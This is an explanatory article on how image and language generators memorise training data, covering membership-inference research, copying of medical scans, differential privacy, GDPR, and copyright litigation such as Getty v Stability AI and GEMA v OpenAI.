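Testing many images together works better than testing one at a time. Qi and colleagues report an AUC above 0.95 for sets of 30 images on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Averaging 30 weak scores cancels much of the random variation, so a photographer with a large portfolio has a better chance of proving that it was used in training than someone with a single portrait. But averaging does not cancel systematic differences between the suspected images and the comparison images, so larger sets need an even better matched comparison.

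The results for newer models are less convincing for this reason. Qi and colleagues compared LAION images with Flickr photographs published since January 2025, after filtering to make the two groups similar. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, one older test had an AUC of 0.35. A test that detects nothing should score about 0.5, so the two groups probably still differed in how hard they were to denoise. Qi and colleagues also report success on DALL·E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, but outsiders don't know whether those models were trained on the LAION images in the test.

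### Testing a model from outside

Bohacek and Farid also applied the variation method described earlier for Midjourney to Stable Diffusion, where it can judge individual images. A strength setting limits how far a variation may depart from the supplied picture. They generate ten variations at each of six strengths, record the distance from the picture to the closest variation at each strength, and feed the six distances to a simple classifier.

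The main test used 100 pairs of similar street photographs from around San Francisco, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned on one photograph from each pair. The classifier was right 85% of the time, and it found 74% of the training photographs at a false-positive rate of 1%. The comparison is fair because both halves were taken on the same walks with the same phone. But the model had just been fine-tuned on only 100 pictures, which is very different from training on hundreds of millions.

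The classifier did even better, at 93%, on 74 images from the original training set of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Carlini and colleagues had already extracted these images, and the controls were pictures made by DALL·E 2. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method works on ordinary training images, which the model cannot reproduce. Bohacek and Farid expect it to work on those too, but the weak results in the table give reason to doubt this.

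### Copies of patients' scans

Hospitals have much smaller image collections than web companies, so their models are more likely to copy training images. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained latent diffusion models without prompts on four collections of medical images. They generated as many synthetic scans from each model as there were training scans, then searched for copies using a network trained to recognise altered versions of the same scan.

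The table gives the results for one of the two model designs. The last column shows the share of copies when training used randomly flipped and slightly rotated scans.

| Scans | Training scans | Training scans reproduced | Synthetic scans that were copies | Copies with flips and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart arteries, CT | 242 | 41% | 83% | 76% |
| Knee, MRI | 904 | 48% | 87% | 62% |
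| Brain, MRI | 1,000 | 31% | 51% | 6% |
| X-rays | 10,000 | 33% | 55% | 7% |

Across both designs, the models reproduced 37% of the training scans on average, and 69% of the synthetic scans were copies. A program that returned training scans at random would cover about 63% of the training set in the same number of attempts, because it would repeat some scans and miss others.

The detection network sometimes reports false matches. When Dar and colleagues compared the synthetic scans with real scans that were not used in training, it reported matches for 2% of the brain scans and 6% of the X-rays. The rates after ordinary training are far higher, but the rate for X-rays after training with flips and rotations is also 6%, so some or all of those matches may be false.

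Two radiologists also graded samples of the detected copies. Of 25 heart scans, the first judged 16 to be exact copies, apart from changes such as rotation or contrast, and the second judged 22. Of 50 X-rays, the first judged 6 to be exact and the second 13. Both judged most of the others to be copies with small differences, such as missing vessels.

Training on more images reduced copying, especially when the number of training steps stayed the same. When Dar and colleagues kept the number of passes through the data fixed, the model reproduced 33% of 10,000 X-rays but 18% of 20,000. When they kept the number of training steps fixed instead, it reproduced only 6% of the 20,000. This fits the earlier finding that larger training sets take more steps before copying begins.

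### Sharing synthetic scans instead of real ones

Researchers often propose sharing synthetic scans on the assumption that they belong to no patient. For the models above, that assumption was false for most of the scans. Removing names does not solve the problem. Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, cite a study that matched brain scans to the right person with 100% accuracy from the shape of the brain, so someone who has one scan of a patient could recognise a copy of another. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) even links the traces that de-identification leaves in captions to a higher risk of memorisation in synthetic chest X-rays.

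A hospital can compare each synthetic scan with the training set and discard those that are too similar, but the result depends on the similarity measure. Scardace and colleagues count a scan as a near-duplicate if the patient's anatomy is still recognisable despite local distortions, and they found that general-purpose measures often misjudge such cases. *CheXGenBench* (2025) uses a network that estimates whether two chest X-rays come from the same patient, and counts a synthetic X-ray as re-identified if its score with any training image passes a threshold. This reflects the risk to patients better than pixel distance does, but a patient can still be exposed if the network misses the match.

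Patients with rare features, such as an unusual implant, are harder to protect than others. In *Can Diffusion Models Generalize?*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) planted artificial marks in medical training images to stand in for such features. With ordinary training, models could either reproduce the marks exactly, which exposes the patient, or leave them out, which makes the synthetic data useless for similar patients. A filter that removes every recognisable rare case also makes the data useless for these patients.

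Sharing only filtered images is still safer than sharing the model, because outsiders with the model can generate as many unfiltered scans as they like and run the membership tests that need its noise predictions. But neither method puts a limit on what a determined outsider could learn.

### Limiting the influence of each image

Differential privacy does set such a limit. It requires that training with or without any one image gives almost the same range of possible models. In mathematical terms, for any possible set of results,

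P(result with the image) ≤ e^ε · P(result without the image) + δ

where ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε means more privacy.

Differential privacy limits every membership test, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The share of training images a test finds can't exceed e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a test can find at most about 2.7% of the training images when ε is 1, and about 20% when ε is 3. When ε is 8, the limit is nearly 100%, so the guarantee gives almost no protection, although real attacks may find far fewer images. Carlini and colleagues' 71% would be impossible for any ε below about 4.3.

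To do this, developers calculate the gradient, the proposed change to the weights, separately for each image in a training update. They shorten any gradient above a fixed length, then add random noise to the total. The noise hides the details of any one image, but the model can still learn features that thousands of images share. The noise also slows learning and hides rare features, which are often the reason for collecting medical images.

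Carlini and colleagues found no existing method of differentially private training with an acceptable balance between privacy and quality, and *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, lists cases in which such training failed or did not converge. Training first on public images and applying the protection only while fine-tuning on private ones gave better results. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used this approach in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) to reduce the best private FID on CIFAR-10 from 26.2 to 9.8 (lower is better), still well above the roughly 3 that ordinary models reach. This approach does not protect the people in the public images.

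Do and Alabi found in 2026 that differential privacy remained an effective defence against their test. Scardace and colleagues think it is still hard to establish whether training with differential privacy reduces copying without making medical images useless.

The guarantee also covers a single entry in the training set, and one person may appear in several entries. If a portrait appears 100 times, the limit for all the copies together is 100 times ε, so even a strict ε of 0.1 becomes 10. Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 copies. Developers would have to remove duplicates first, or limit the combined influence of all the images of one person.

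### When a model contains personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. If a model's weights contain such information, anyone who stores or distributes the model needs a legal basis, and people can ask to see their data or have it deleted. The United States has no equivalent general law. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, protects identifiable patient information, but Scardace and colleagues say it gives little guidance on memorisation.

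In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data, because they contain only word fragments and the numerical relations between them. One could say the same of an image model, which has no stored pictures to look up. That December, in Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, focused instead on what someone could get out of a model. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data of any person in the training set, or obtain them through queries, even by accident. The board says regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, and can check, among other things, the model's resistance to membership inference and extraction.

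Suppose researchers can extract 100 portraits from a model trained on 160 million images. The model would not be anonymous under the board's test, because the test applies to each person. The average chance that a given training image is among those extracted is less than one in a million, but the risk is high for the 100 people in the portraits. A recognisable face is personal data, particularly when the prompt that produces it is the person's name, as with Ann Graham Lotz. The GDPR also covers published data, so it applies even if the photograph was already on the web.

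The strongest objection is that extracting images takes too much effort. Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million images to find about a hundred copies, and few people would do that. But they needed so many because they didn't know which images the model had copied. Someone curious about one person only has to prompt the model with that person's name repeatedly, because each copied image came up in at least 2% of attempts. This method is therefore reasonably likely to be used against the people whose images the model reproduces.

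The developer could remove the 100 portraits from the weights, or filter prompts and outputs if people can use the model only through a service. The developer would then have to show that the remaining risk is insignificant, and a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of that, as it was for the pruned models. Current membership tests on large models reveal very little about someone whose photograph nobody can extract, so there may be nothing identifiable to delete. But a recognisable likeness that copies no photograph, such as the Obama portrait described earlier, is arguably personal data too, and a count of copied images would miss it.

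Whether a medical model contains personal data may depend on who holds it. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with names replaced by codes are not always personal data for every recipient. It depends on whether the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people. A copied brain scan without a name might therefore be anonymous for a company that has no other scans of the patient, but not for a hospital or insurer that does. A developer who publishes the weights cannot know which kind of recipient will download them.

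## Whether a model that can reproduce an image contains a copy of it

Europe's data protection regulators consider whether anyone could obtain a person's data from a model, whereas copyright infringement depends on whether someone has copied a work without permission. With an image generator, this can happen at three points. Developers copy images to build a training set and train on it. They then keep, sell or publish the trained weights, which might count as copies of some of those images. The model may also generate a picture that closely resembles somebody's photograph or drawing. A court can find infringement at one of these points but not at the others. Memorisation matters most for the weights and the outputs.

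Hardly anyone disputes that developers copy images during training. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, Stability accepted that it had stored the training images on Amazon's cloud servers and copied them temporarily into graphics card memory. The dispute is over whether the law permits this. US courts apply fair use, an exception that weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, though rights holders can usually opt out.

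### The argument that weights contain copies

Stable Diffusion produced a near-copy of Ann Graham Lotz's portrait when Carlini and colleagues prompted it with her name. The details of that picture must have come from the prompt, the random starting noise or the weights. The prompt is 15 characters long, far too short to describe a particular photograph, and many different random starts gave the same picture, so the details came from the weights.

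Under copyright law, an object can be a copy of a work even if a person can't see the work by looking at it. The UK's copyright act counts storing a work "in any medium by electronic means" as copying. The US act defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann have argued that encoding a work in model weights meets this definition, according to a passage quoted in *The rare bug is an existential threat*, from the newsletter aicopyright.

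Reproducing an image is stronger evidence that the weights contain a copy when the input is short, because a longer input can itself supply details of the image. A search guided by the image, such as DoRI, therefore gives weaker evidence than a prompt containing only a name. Reproduction is also weak evidence for plain pictures such as clear skies, which a model can match without having memorised any of them, so the argument needs a control comparison like Majhi and Bagchi's.

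### The argument that they do not

The opposing argument starts from the limited effect that each image has on the weights during training, which means the weights mostly record what images have in common. A technical primer agreed by both sides in the Getty case confirms this limited effect. Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI* (2026) cautiously states that developers don't generally design models to store expressive content, though memorisation may occur.

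The weights are also too small to hold every training image, which was one reason to doubt the collage argument. Thomas Brox, Stability's expert witness, made the same point to the London court by comparing the LAION-5B images, at about 220 terabytes, with the 3.44-gigabyte file of Stable Diffusion 1.4's weights. Researchers have recovered only a small number of training images, which also suggests that the weights do not hold them all.

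Some lawyers add that no part of the weights corresponds to any particular work. Förster (2026) attributes this objection to the German legal scholar Alexander Peukert, who also holds that a model's parameters are not a copy in the technical sense. On a related view, a copy is made only when someone prompts the model and it generates the image.

### Three test cases

A diffusion model's weights are only numbers, and a program has to turn them into a picture, but this doesn't rule out that they contain a copy of an image. A JPEG file is undoubtedly a copy of a picture, and it also consists of numbers that a program has to turn into a picture. Instead of listing the colours of the pixels, the file divides the picture into small blocks and stores rounded strengths of wave patterns for each. A program then adds up the patterns to rebuild an approximation of the picture.

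The bytes that belong to a JPEG can be identified, while Kowalczuk and colleagues could not find a fixed set of weights responsible for a memorised image. But some archive programs compress many files together, so that the data for one file depend on the others. If the law required a separate location for each work, someone could avoid copyright by using such a program. The difficulty of locating the image matters more for the remedy than for whether the model contains a copy, because nobody can delete a picture from the weights as they would delete a file.

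Suppose a model trained on 160 million images returns one portrait whenever a user types the sitter's name, and copies nothing else. The file-size calculation shows that the weights can't store all the training images, but it doesn't rule out their storing one. The 107 images that Carlini and colleagues recovered would fit into about 5 megabytes as 50-kilobyte JPEGs, or 0.16% of the model file. Copyright protects each work separately, so the tiny share of recoverable images limits how many photographers have a claim but doesn't weaken the claim of the one whose portrait the model reproduces.

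It also doesn't matter much that the model returns the portrait only some of the time. A program that stored a photograph and displayed it once every fifty runs would still contain it.

If a model reproduces none of its training images, the first argument gives no reason to think that its weights contain a copy. The weights depend on the images only as an average depends on the numbers that went into it. The developer still made copies while developing the model, and a copyright owner would have to argue that this alone makes the weights unlawful, as Getty did in London.

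A failed search can't prove that a model reproduces nothing, so a court has to rely on the burden of proof. A copyright owner who can't make the model produce the work usually can't prove that the weights contain it.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

The English ruling is *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, which Justice Joanna Smith handed down in the High Court on 4 November 2025. Getty had alleged that Stability scraped millions of its photographs for training and that some of Stable Diffusion's outputs infringed its copyright. It dropped both claims shortly before closing arguments. Getty had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the examples of copying.

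The remaining copyright claim concerned the model's weights. UK law prohibits importing or distributing an article if you know, or have reason to believe, that it is an "infringing copy". An imported article counts as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making the weights had required copying its photographs, so the weights were an infringing copy. It expressly did not argue that the weights contained its photographs.

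Stability replied that an article has to be a physical object, and that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Justice Smith rejected the first point, reasoning that people now store works in the cloud and authors would lose protection if the law covered only discs and paper. She accepted the second, relying on *Sony v Ball* (2004), in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second that it held a copy of Sony's data. She found that the weights were exposed to Getty's photographs during training but never contained them, so they were never an infringing copy.

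Memorisation came up at the trial but did not decide the outcome. The experts for both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to training images, and the primer attributed this mainly to duplicates and unusual images in the training data. But nobody had shown that the model had memorised any Getty photograph, and Getty said it did not need to show this. Getty asked the court to treat the weights like those in the test case where the model reproduces nothing.

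Justice Smith nevertheless described the weights in general terms, as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". This is fair for nearly all of Stable Diffusion's training images, but not for the few that researchers have extracted. Brox's evidence, which she accepted, showed that the weights can't store every training image, but they could still store some. A photographer who could make the model reproduce a particular picture would have a better case than Getty had, though Stability would cite Justice Smith's description in its defence.

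The judge added that if she had misread the statute, each download of Stable Diffusion in the UK would count as importing a copy. Users there had downloaded several versions, perhaps millions of times. Stability's online service, DreamStudio, would not be affected, because it ran on servers abroad and never sent the weights to users. She also found that Stability knew the facts that would have made the weights infringing. The evidence included a February 2023 email in which an employee wrote that none of the models in development was fit for release because of problems including the copying of logos and copyrighted artworks.

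Getty won part of its trade mark claim, over generated images that carried its watermarks. A watermark that appears on many training photographs is easy for a model to learn, as are the product photographs that shops reuse. English law therefore attached liability to a repeated element in the outputs, but through a right in the mark, not in any photograph.

In December 2025, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Justice Smith of the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She called the point novel and important and noted that no court had considered it for an AI model. She refused Stability permission to appeal the trade mark findings. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026. No judgment appears to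 have been published by early December 2026.

The appeal can't settle whether training is legal, or whether near-copies in outputs are. Justice Smith dismissed those claims and recorded in the order that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on them. The appeal is also unlikely to settle whether a model that has memorised a work is an infringing copy, because Getty built its case on the process of training. If Getty wins, even a model that reproduces nothing could be an infringing copy in the UK, but a loss would leave open whether a model that reproduces a photograph is one.

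### GEMA v OpenAI

A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled on a model that did reproduce protected works. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) records that GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT plain questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, with web search disabled. ChatGPT returned altered versions of the lyrics. Both sides accepted that the lyrics had been in the training data.

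The court held that it could establish memorisation by comparing the original with the answer to a simple prompt. The argument from Ann Graham Lotz's name uses the same reasoning. *Groundbreaking Ruling* (2025), by the picture agencies' association CEPIC, translates the court's definition, under which a model memorises when it does more than extract information from the training data and takes over the data completely.

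The court concluded that memorised lyrics are a reproduction under German law because they are physically fixed in the model and people can perceive them indirectly. Nobody has to identify a separate set of data in the model that corresponds to the song. The law firm CMS reports that the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread over many parameters, as long as the model could return them in recognisable form.

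The probabilities a language model assigns to a text are also useful evidence of memorisation. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a passage on the probability the model gave each successive word fragment of the memorised text, which was often close to 100%. If each of 200 fragments had a probability of 99%, the model would produce the whole text in about 13% of attempts. At 50% each, it would do so about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. A long match in response to a short question is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence. Image models don't give a probability for each part of a picture, so a court would have to rely on a similarity measure or on how often the same picture recurs.

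OpenAI also argued that the exception for text and data mining covered its copying. The court applied the exception to the copies OpenAI made to build its training set, but not to memorisation during training, because memorisation does more than prepare the data for analysis. Memorisation therefore also affects whether training is legal. The exception might protect a developer whose model learns only general patterns, but not one whose model retains the works.

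The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and in ChatGPT's answers, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and held it liable for damages. The ruling is not final, and an appeal is pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. German scholars disagree about it. Förster contrasts Peukert's criticism with Hofmann's view that the ruling is convincing at its core.

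The outcomes of the London and Munich cases both fit the rule that a model's weights contain a copy of a work if someone can recover the work from them without supplying it. Getty conceded that the weights contained no copies of its works, and it showed no output derived from one. GEMA proved that OpenAI's models could return song lyrics. The courts' general descriptions of a model do conflict, because the English judge described weights as learned patterns while the Munich court was prepared to find that they contained the lyrics.

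### A ruling on a system that includes a diffusion model

On 31 July 2026, the Munich court applied its approach to generated music in a case GEMA had brought against Suno, an American company whose service turns text prompts into recordings. The judgment describes Suno's system as a combination of a transformer and a diffusion model that learned to remove noise from audio (LG München I, 2026). The court ordered Suno not to store five songs, and the chorus of a sixth, in Germany "in the form of parameters or other data structures" in such a model. The case is relevant to image generators because the diffusion part works much as Stable Diffusion does. But the court treated the two networks as one model, so the ruling doesn't establish that the diffusion part held the songs.

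The evidence was also more open to dispute than in the OpenAI case. GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno the song's full lyrics, its title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s", but nothing about the melody. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and four times for "Mambo No. 5". Suno returns two recordings per prompt, so GEMA had about 352 versions of "Atemlos" to choose from. If a system had a 1% chance per recording of producing a similar melody by accident, the chance of at least one match among 352 would be 97%.

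GEMA argued that the matches were not accidents. It said the other recordings infringed too, that it had picked the clearest example of each, and that lyrics determine little of a melody beyond which syllables are stressed. The best way to address the selection problem would be to count how many of the 352 recordings match and to run the same test with songs outside the training data.

Where a company keeps its weights also mattered. Suno trained its model in the United States but stored it on servers in Germany to serve German users faster, so the court had copies of the weights in Germany to consider. Stability, by contrast, had kept everything for DreamStudio abroad.

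### Liability for near-copies in outputs

If a model generates a near-copy, a court has to decide who made it. In the OpenAI case, the Munich court held the operators responsible because they control how the model answers. It accepted that a user who provokes the copy can become responsible instead, but a simple question about a song doesn't count as provocation. For image generators, the operator would seem to be responsible if a user types "unisex t-shirts" and receives a real shop's photograph. Entering a long training caption 500 times to extract a particular picture looks more like provocation.

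The EU's highest court may soon address a similar point. In November 2026 one of its advisers suggested that Google could be liable when answers from its Gemini system infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The case concerns news articles, and the judges don't have to follow their adviser.

The operator of a hosted service can block a prompt, as Stability did with those in Getty's evidence, or check an image before showing it. The developer of a downloadable model cannot, so a copyright owner who wants to sue that developer depends more heavily on the claim that the weights are a copy. According to commentary that aicopyright quotes, if a language model contains a Harry Potter novel and has been downloaded a million times, each download could count as an unlawful distribution of the book. By the same reasoning, a million downloads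 of an image model with 107 memorised pictures would amount to 107 million copies.

### The US Copyright Office and its critics

In the United States, no court has yet decided whether the weights of an image generator are a copy. The most detailed official discussion is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released as a pre-publication draft on 9 May 2025 (Center for Art Law, 2025). The Office took the view that copying or distributing weights can infringe copyright if the model has retained protected expression from a work. On this view, the deciding fact is whether the model memorised the particular work, as it was in Munich.

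The report doesn't bind the courts. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training* argues that the Office repeatedly confuses using works to train a model with using the model to make similar works. That distinction is sound for a model that reproduces none of its training images, but it is harder to maintain for a memorised image, because training made the model able to reproduce it.

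*Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the Houston Law Review, defends training as fair use but proposes that courts examine outputs separately, use by use, and says that near-copies of training works may infringe. It objects most strongly to the Copyright Office's theory that new, non-infringing images can count against fair use simply because they flood the market for the same kind of work. That harm doesn't depend on memorisation, since a generator that never copied a picture could still take commissions from illustrators.

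### Andersen v Stability AI

The artists who sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in 2023, and later added Runway, make a legal version of the collage argument, alleging that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of their works. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed the claim to proceed, reasoning that it could not be dismissed at that stage just because the works might be present as mathematical representations. He found only that the allegation was plausible enough to investigate, and the artists still have to prove it.

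The technical evidence supports a narrower claim than the artists make. They would have a stronger case if they showed that Stable Diffusion can reproduce specific drawings of theirs. For a drawing that the model can't reproduce, they would need something like Getty's argument that copying during training is enough, or a theory based on the similarity of particular outputs.

PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the judge in the artists' case has set the hearing for 29 September 2027. He will then consider whether the artists can represent a larger group and whether either side can win without a trial. Copyright claims remain against all four companies, and no trial date exists. The first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026 and will probably include new measurements of what the models can reproduce.

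### The studios' case against Midjourney

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. allege that Midjourney trained on images of their characters without permission and lets users generate pictures of them. Grant (2026), in *Midjourney strikes back*, names Yoda, Bugs Bunny and Bart Simpson among the characters the studios own. US copyright can protect a character as well as a particular picture of it, so the studios don't need to show that an output matches a specific film frame. A drawing of Yoda in a new pose could infringe, although similarity tests for memorised images would classify it as new.

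Midjourney's main defence is fair use. In a filing of 29 June 2026, it asked the court to make the studios disclose how they use AI, after a ruling earlier that month had refused this. It argued that if the studios also train models on other people's works, this would show that the industry considers the practice fair. It also accused them of "unclean hands", meaning they had done what they complain about. The studios' lead lawyer has called the company's requests a fishing expedition.

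The two sides also disagree about responsibility for what users generate. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court, in a case between the internet provider Cox and Sony, limited internet providers' liability for copyright infringement by their customers. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that Midjourney has asked the court to narrow the studios' case, citing that ruling. The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. An internet provider carries files that its customers choose, whereas an image generator creates the picture. Whether the court treats Midjourney like an internet provider could therefore matter more than any measurement of copying.

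### The EVOX suit over car photographs

In July 2026 EVOX Productions, which photographs cars for commercial use, sued Stability AI, Runway, Hugging Face and DeviantArt. It alleges that the companies used at least 100,000 of its photographs without permission, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. EVOX says about 104,000 of them were in the LAION datasets used to train Stable Diffusion. No court has tested these claims.

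Stability, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court on 12 October to dismiss EVOX's suit. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), Stability argues that training was fair use and that EVOX sued too late, since the model and the collections had been public since October 2022. It also argues that users, not Stability, generate the outputs, and that EVOX is trying to protect a photographic "look" of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting, which copyright does not cover.

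That last defence depends on what the model reproduces. Thousands of photographs of cars, taken from the same height against the same background, resemble the repeated product pictures that Stable Diffusion copied as templates. If an output shows a new car in the same setting, Stability's description seems accurate, and the model has learned a style. If it shows a car from one of the photographs, with the same reflections but a different paint colour, it is a partial copy of that photograph. Because the collection contains so many similar pictures, EVOX may find it hard to show which photograph an output came from.

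Runway and DeviantArt add that they did not train the model, and DeviantArt says that its service only used the finished one. This defence is much weaker if the weights contain copies of EVOX's photographs, because a company that installs the weights on its own servers has then made copies too, even if it never handled the training set. The hearing is set for 11 January 2027.
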